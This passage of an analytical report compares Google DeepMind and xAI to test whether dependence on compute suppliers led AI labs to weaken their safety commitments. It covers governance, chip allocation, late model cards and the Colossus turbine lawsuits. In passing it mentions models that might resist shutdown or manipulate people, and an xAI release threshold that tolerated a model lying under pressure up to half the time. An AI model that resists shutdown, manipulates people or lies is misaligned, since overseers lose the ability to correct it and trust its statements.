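Even if compute was the reason, it is unclear whether safety suffered. Outside researchers can examine an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one, but anyone can remove its safeguards, and Meta cannot recall it once people have downloaded it.

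## Google DeepMind and xAI, whose parent companies own the data centres

Like Meta's lab, Google DeepMind and xAI belong to companies that own large data centres, so neither depends on an outside cloud provider for most of its chips. If labs drop their commitments because they depend on suppliers, these two should have kept theirs better than OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepMind has the longest history to examine, because Google bought it in 2014 on conditions that its founders hoped would limit Google's control.

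### The ethics board that Google promised

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017). Jaan Tallinn, an early investor who did not take part in the negotiations, told the newspaper that DeepMind chose Google over a better financial offer partly because Google promised a neutral board.

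Google's computing power also attracted DeepMind, but the company was not desperate for it. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article based on 25 mostly anonymous sources, DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to pay for research by designing games. Hassabis thought Google's money and computers would bring AGI sooner, and that he could have them without giving up control.

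Hodson also described a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which the board would control DeepMind's core technology if the company ever built AGI, and Google could not take it over alone. All three founders reportedly sat on the board. Like the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, the agreement would have mattered most once AGI existed, and it gave the founders less protection before then.

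The public could not check whether the board did anything. DeepMind refused to name the board's members, and Hassabis said in 2016 that its main purpose so far had been to educate those members about the issues.

### How the talks about independence ended

DeepMind's managers spent years asking Google for more autonomy. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the founders had considered a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

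The 2014 agreement is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke it or the 2021 board replaced the original one. But a board of Google executives is not the neutral board that Tallinn thought Google had promised.

Google had already absorbed part of DeepMind in November 2018, when it took over the division that made software for British hospitals. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind gave the hospitals three days' notice of the takeover, but said no contract would move to Google without their consent.

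DeepMind could not easily have left Google, because it depended on Google's money. In 2017 it billed other companies in Alphabet, Google's parent group, £54 million and still lost £282 million. Alphabet was therefore covering about £336 million of costs, including £200 million for staff. An independent DeepMind would have needed new backers to pay its researchers, and still more money to replace the computers it used to train systems such as AlphaGo, its Go-playing program.

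None of these accounts mentions a threat to withhold money or chips. Google did not need to make one because, as DeepMind's only shareholder, it could refuse to grant independence. The need for compute therefore probably mattered most in 2014, when it helped persuade the founders to sell. Hassabis still had some leverage afterwards, because Google did not want his researchers to leave for Facebook or Apple, but not enough to win independence.

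### How Google divides its chips

By Epoch AI's median estimates, DeepMind had almost as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. DeepMind's researchers still have to compete for that compute with Google's products and cloud customers, according to *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star.

Google used to have a second lab, Google Brain, where each researcher received credits to spend in an internal market for chips. The price rose and fell with demand. Researchers pooled their credits for big experiments, and some used the credits of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind to catch up with OpenAI, and work on Gemini, Google's main model, took priority.

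Individual researchers still have a pool of chips, but it shrinks whenever Google trains a large model. Andrew Dai, a former DeepMind researcher, said that one training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work. He said researchers who want more compute now often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next Gemini.

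Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said that researchers who stay out of the main training effort may get no chips. He is now chief scientist at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Safety researchers rely on this research, so the same pressure could affect them. But McGrath was talking about researchers in general and did not say that safety teams had lost compute.

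Outside customers have a stronger claim to Google's chips than these researchers do. One of those customers is Anthropic, which Google partly owns but whose models compete directly with Gemini, according to The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*. By spring 2026 Google's cloud business had more than $460 billion of contracted work still to deliver. Google has to honour those contracts, but it can take chips away from its own researchers whenever its priorities change. A lab with a good contract can therefore have a more secure supply of compute than a lab whose parent owns the chips. Dai, who left to found a company, said that a startup that pays for a year of compute knows it will get it.

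Google said it allocates compute through a "rigorous, ongoing process" that balances customers' needs against long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that making sure DeepMind can build the best models comes first, because everything else at Google depends on them. According to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* (2026), Google did not dispute Bloomberg's account but replied that the whole industry was short of compute.

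The chips are expensive even for Google, which planned to spend up to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026. Its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2004. Google therefore has a reason to rent chips to customers who pay now, much as OpenAI has a reason to favour products that bring in revenue.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

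Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, with few people reporting to him. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily management as a senior vice president. A source told Reuters that senior leaders in Google Cloud welcomed the appointment because they expected Kavukcuoglu to make Gemini more useful for selling products (*Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*, Reuters report in The Indian Express).

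SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* says that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had probably won more control over how Google allocates compute. This is an informed guess that no published Google document confirms. Competition explains the reorganisation at least as well. Love, Ghaffary and colleagues reported in *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* that Google was months late with its most powerful model and wanted its AI leaders in one place.

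Hassabis may also have wanted to go. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had forced him out and that he preferred science to running a technology business. Either way, the founder who had negotiated for DeepMind's independence no longer manages it. Some former colleagues suggested to Reuters that he was also the person most willing to put research ahead of revenue. If so, long-term projects have lost an important defender.

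### Two tests of DeepMind's safety promises

In July 2023 Google promised the White House it would publish safety reports on significant new models, and in May 2024 it signed similar commitments at a summit in Seoul. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without the usual model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short card about three weeks later.

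Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, and calling the release experimental did not change the risks they faced. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation.

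A shortage of chips does not explain this delay. The safety tests need compute, but Google said it had already run them, and writing up the results takes almost none. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI, so a more likely reason is that it was in a hurry to release the model.

The second test is Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the February 2025 version, Google presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It argued that one company's precautions protect society only if the others take them too. Anthropic made much the same argument a year later when it withdrew its promise to pause.

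Google reached this position without owing money to a cloud provider, so competition explains it better than dependence on suppliers does. Google has also made parts of the framework stricter. In September 2025 it added the risk of models manipulating people on a large scale and did more to address models that might resist being shut down.

Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Critics fear that the team will have less access and independence. The move may free the team from answering to managers who need to finish a model, but it will also put the team further from the people who build models. There is no evidence that Google is moving the team because of compute.

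### How xAI built Colossus so quickly

Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after its main competitors started, and tried to catch up by building faster than they could. In March 2024 the company chose an empty factory in Memphis for its first large data centre, Colossus. It was running by July, and xAI says construction took 122 days.

The local grid could not supply enough electricity that quickly. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. govt asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI* (2026), xAI used mobile gas turbines instead of waiting months for a connection. Satellite images showed turbines at the site in June 2024, before the county had issued any air permit. xAI eventually ran as many as 35, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15.

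Shelby County's health department granted those permits in July 2025. Environmental and civil rights groups appealed, partly because many nearby residents, most of them Black, had complained for months about the air. xAI said it was following all the rules and called the appeal "politically driven", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025).

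### The lawsuit over the turbines at Colossus 2

xAI used the same method for its second data centre, Colossus 2, but put the turbines about a mile away in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a large stationary source of pollution. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that it did not need one, because the turbines would stay on trailers and were therefore "mobile" and "temporary". The federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite view in January 2026.

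The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 over 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. It estimated that the turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-causing nitrogen oxides a year. By October xAI had 69 turbines at the site, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

The US Justice Department asked the court in June to dismiss the case, arguing that the data centre was vital to national security. The Pentagon was using a version of xAI's Grok model for intelligence and targeting in the conflict with Iran. Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the lawsuit but not end it. She wrote that the government's national security concerns were not relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

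On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan and that the NAACP may sue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. The NAACP's request for an order to stop the turbines during the case was still pending when she ruled. Setty reported on 30 November, in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026), that the government wanted permission to appeal.

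xAI can fairly say that it relied on a written answer from the state regulator. But it went from 27 turbines to 69 after the federal agency had disagreed with that answer. It plans to remove the temporary turbines by July 2027 and replace them with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant, for which it has a permit for 41 turbines, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026).

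Fines alone would probably not have changed xAI's plans, though an order to switch off the turbines would matter far more. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 for each day of violation, or about $45 million for a year. Even if the court treated each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation for a full year, the maximum would be about $3.1 billion. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about the same amount every month once it has the full capacity, under the contract terms disclosed in October 2026.

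xAI had made no special promise about air pollution, so the dispute is not an example of crowding out. It does show that a company may take large legal risks to get compute sooner, even when it owns the chips. xAI did not have to negotiate with a cloud provider, but it still needed electricity and the consent of regulators, and people in Memphis and Southaven had to live with the pollution.

### xAI's legal form, safety policy and merger with SpaceX

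xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which is similar to the public benefit corporations that OpenAI and Anthropic became. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that xAI had given up this status by 9 May 2024 without announcing it. Musk sued OpenAI that same year for abandoning its charitable purpose.

Later in May 2024, while preparing to build Colossus, xAI announced that it had raised $6 billion. The timing is consistent with xAI giving up its public benefit status to please investors who were paying for chips. But it did not need to do so to raise money, since Anthropic has raised far more as a public benefit corporation. Musk may simply have wanted fewer legal duties.

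xAI's safety policy was weak from the start. The company promised at the Seoul summit to publish one by February 2025. It then produced a draft that applied only to future models, promised a final version within three months, and missed that deadline. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a safety report. It published the final policy and a model card for Grok 4 in August.

One threshold in that policy shows how little xAI had committed to. To be acceptable for release, a model had to lie less than half the time on a test of whether it contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Compute is a poor explanation for this low standard, because setting a stricter one would have used no compute, although meeting it might have required more training and delayed a release.

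SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a share deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Musk gave the need for compute as the main reason for this major change in ownership. He argued that AI would soon need more electricity and cooling than data centres on Earth could provide, and that SpaceX could put data centres in orbit. The merger does not seem to have displaced an existing commitment, because xAI had dropped its status as a benefit corporation almost two years earlier.

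Since its merger with xAI, SpaceX has had to choose between using its chips to train Grok and renting them out. Google faces the same choice with Gemini. Both companies have rented some of their chips to Anthropic.

### What the comparison can show

DeepMind and xAI have not kept their safety commitments noticeably better than OpenAI and Anthropic. Google made its safeguards depend on what its competitors did a year before Anthropic took the same step, and both DeepMind and xAI published safety information late. A lab can therefore weaken its commitments without pressure from an outside compute supplier.

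Suppliers may still have had influence at OpenAI or Anthropic, since different causes can lead to the same result. Microsoft's part in choosing OpenAI's directors, for example, is well documented. The comparison also tests only the effect of depending on a supplier, not the effect of a chip shortage, because DeepMind's researchers are short of chips too. At Google, the parent company decides who gets the chips, and it can reassign them more easily than a supplier bound by a contract could.

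DeepMind is the more useful of the two cases because it started with ambitious safeguards and a founder who wanted to keep them. Its owner rejected its bid for independence, but its later lapses look more like effects of competition than of ownership. xAI made few commitments to begin with, and Musk's own preferences could explain most of its decisions.

Two labs are too few to isolate the effect of who owns the chips, because DeepMind and xAI also differ from OpenAI and Anthropic in age, leadership and sources of revenue. Better evidence would come from a single lab whose chip supply changed a great deal while its leaders and competitors stayed the same, but neither DeepMind nor xAI has had such a change.
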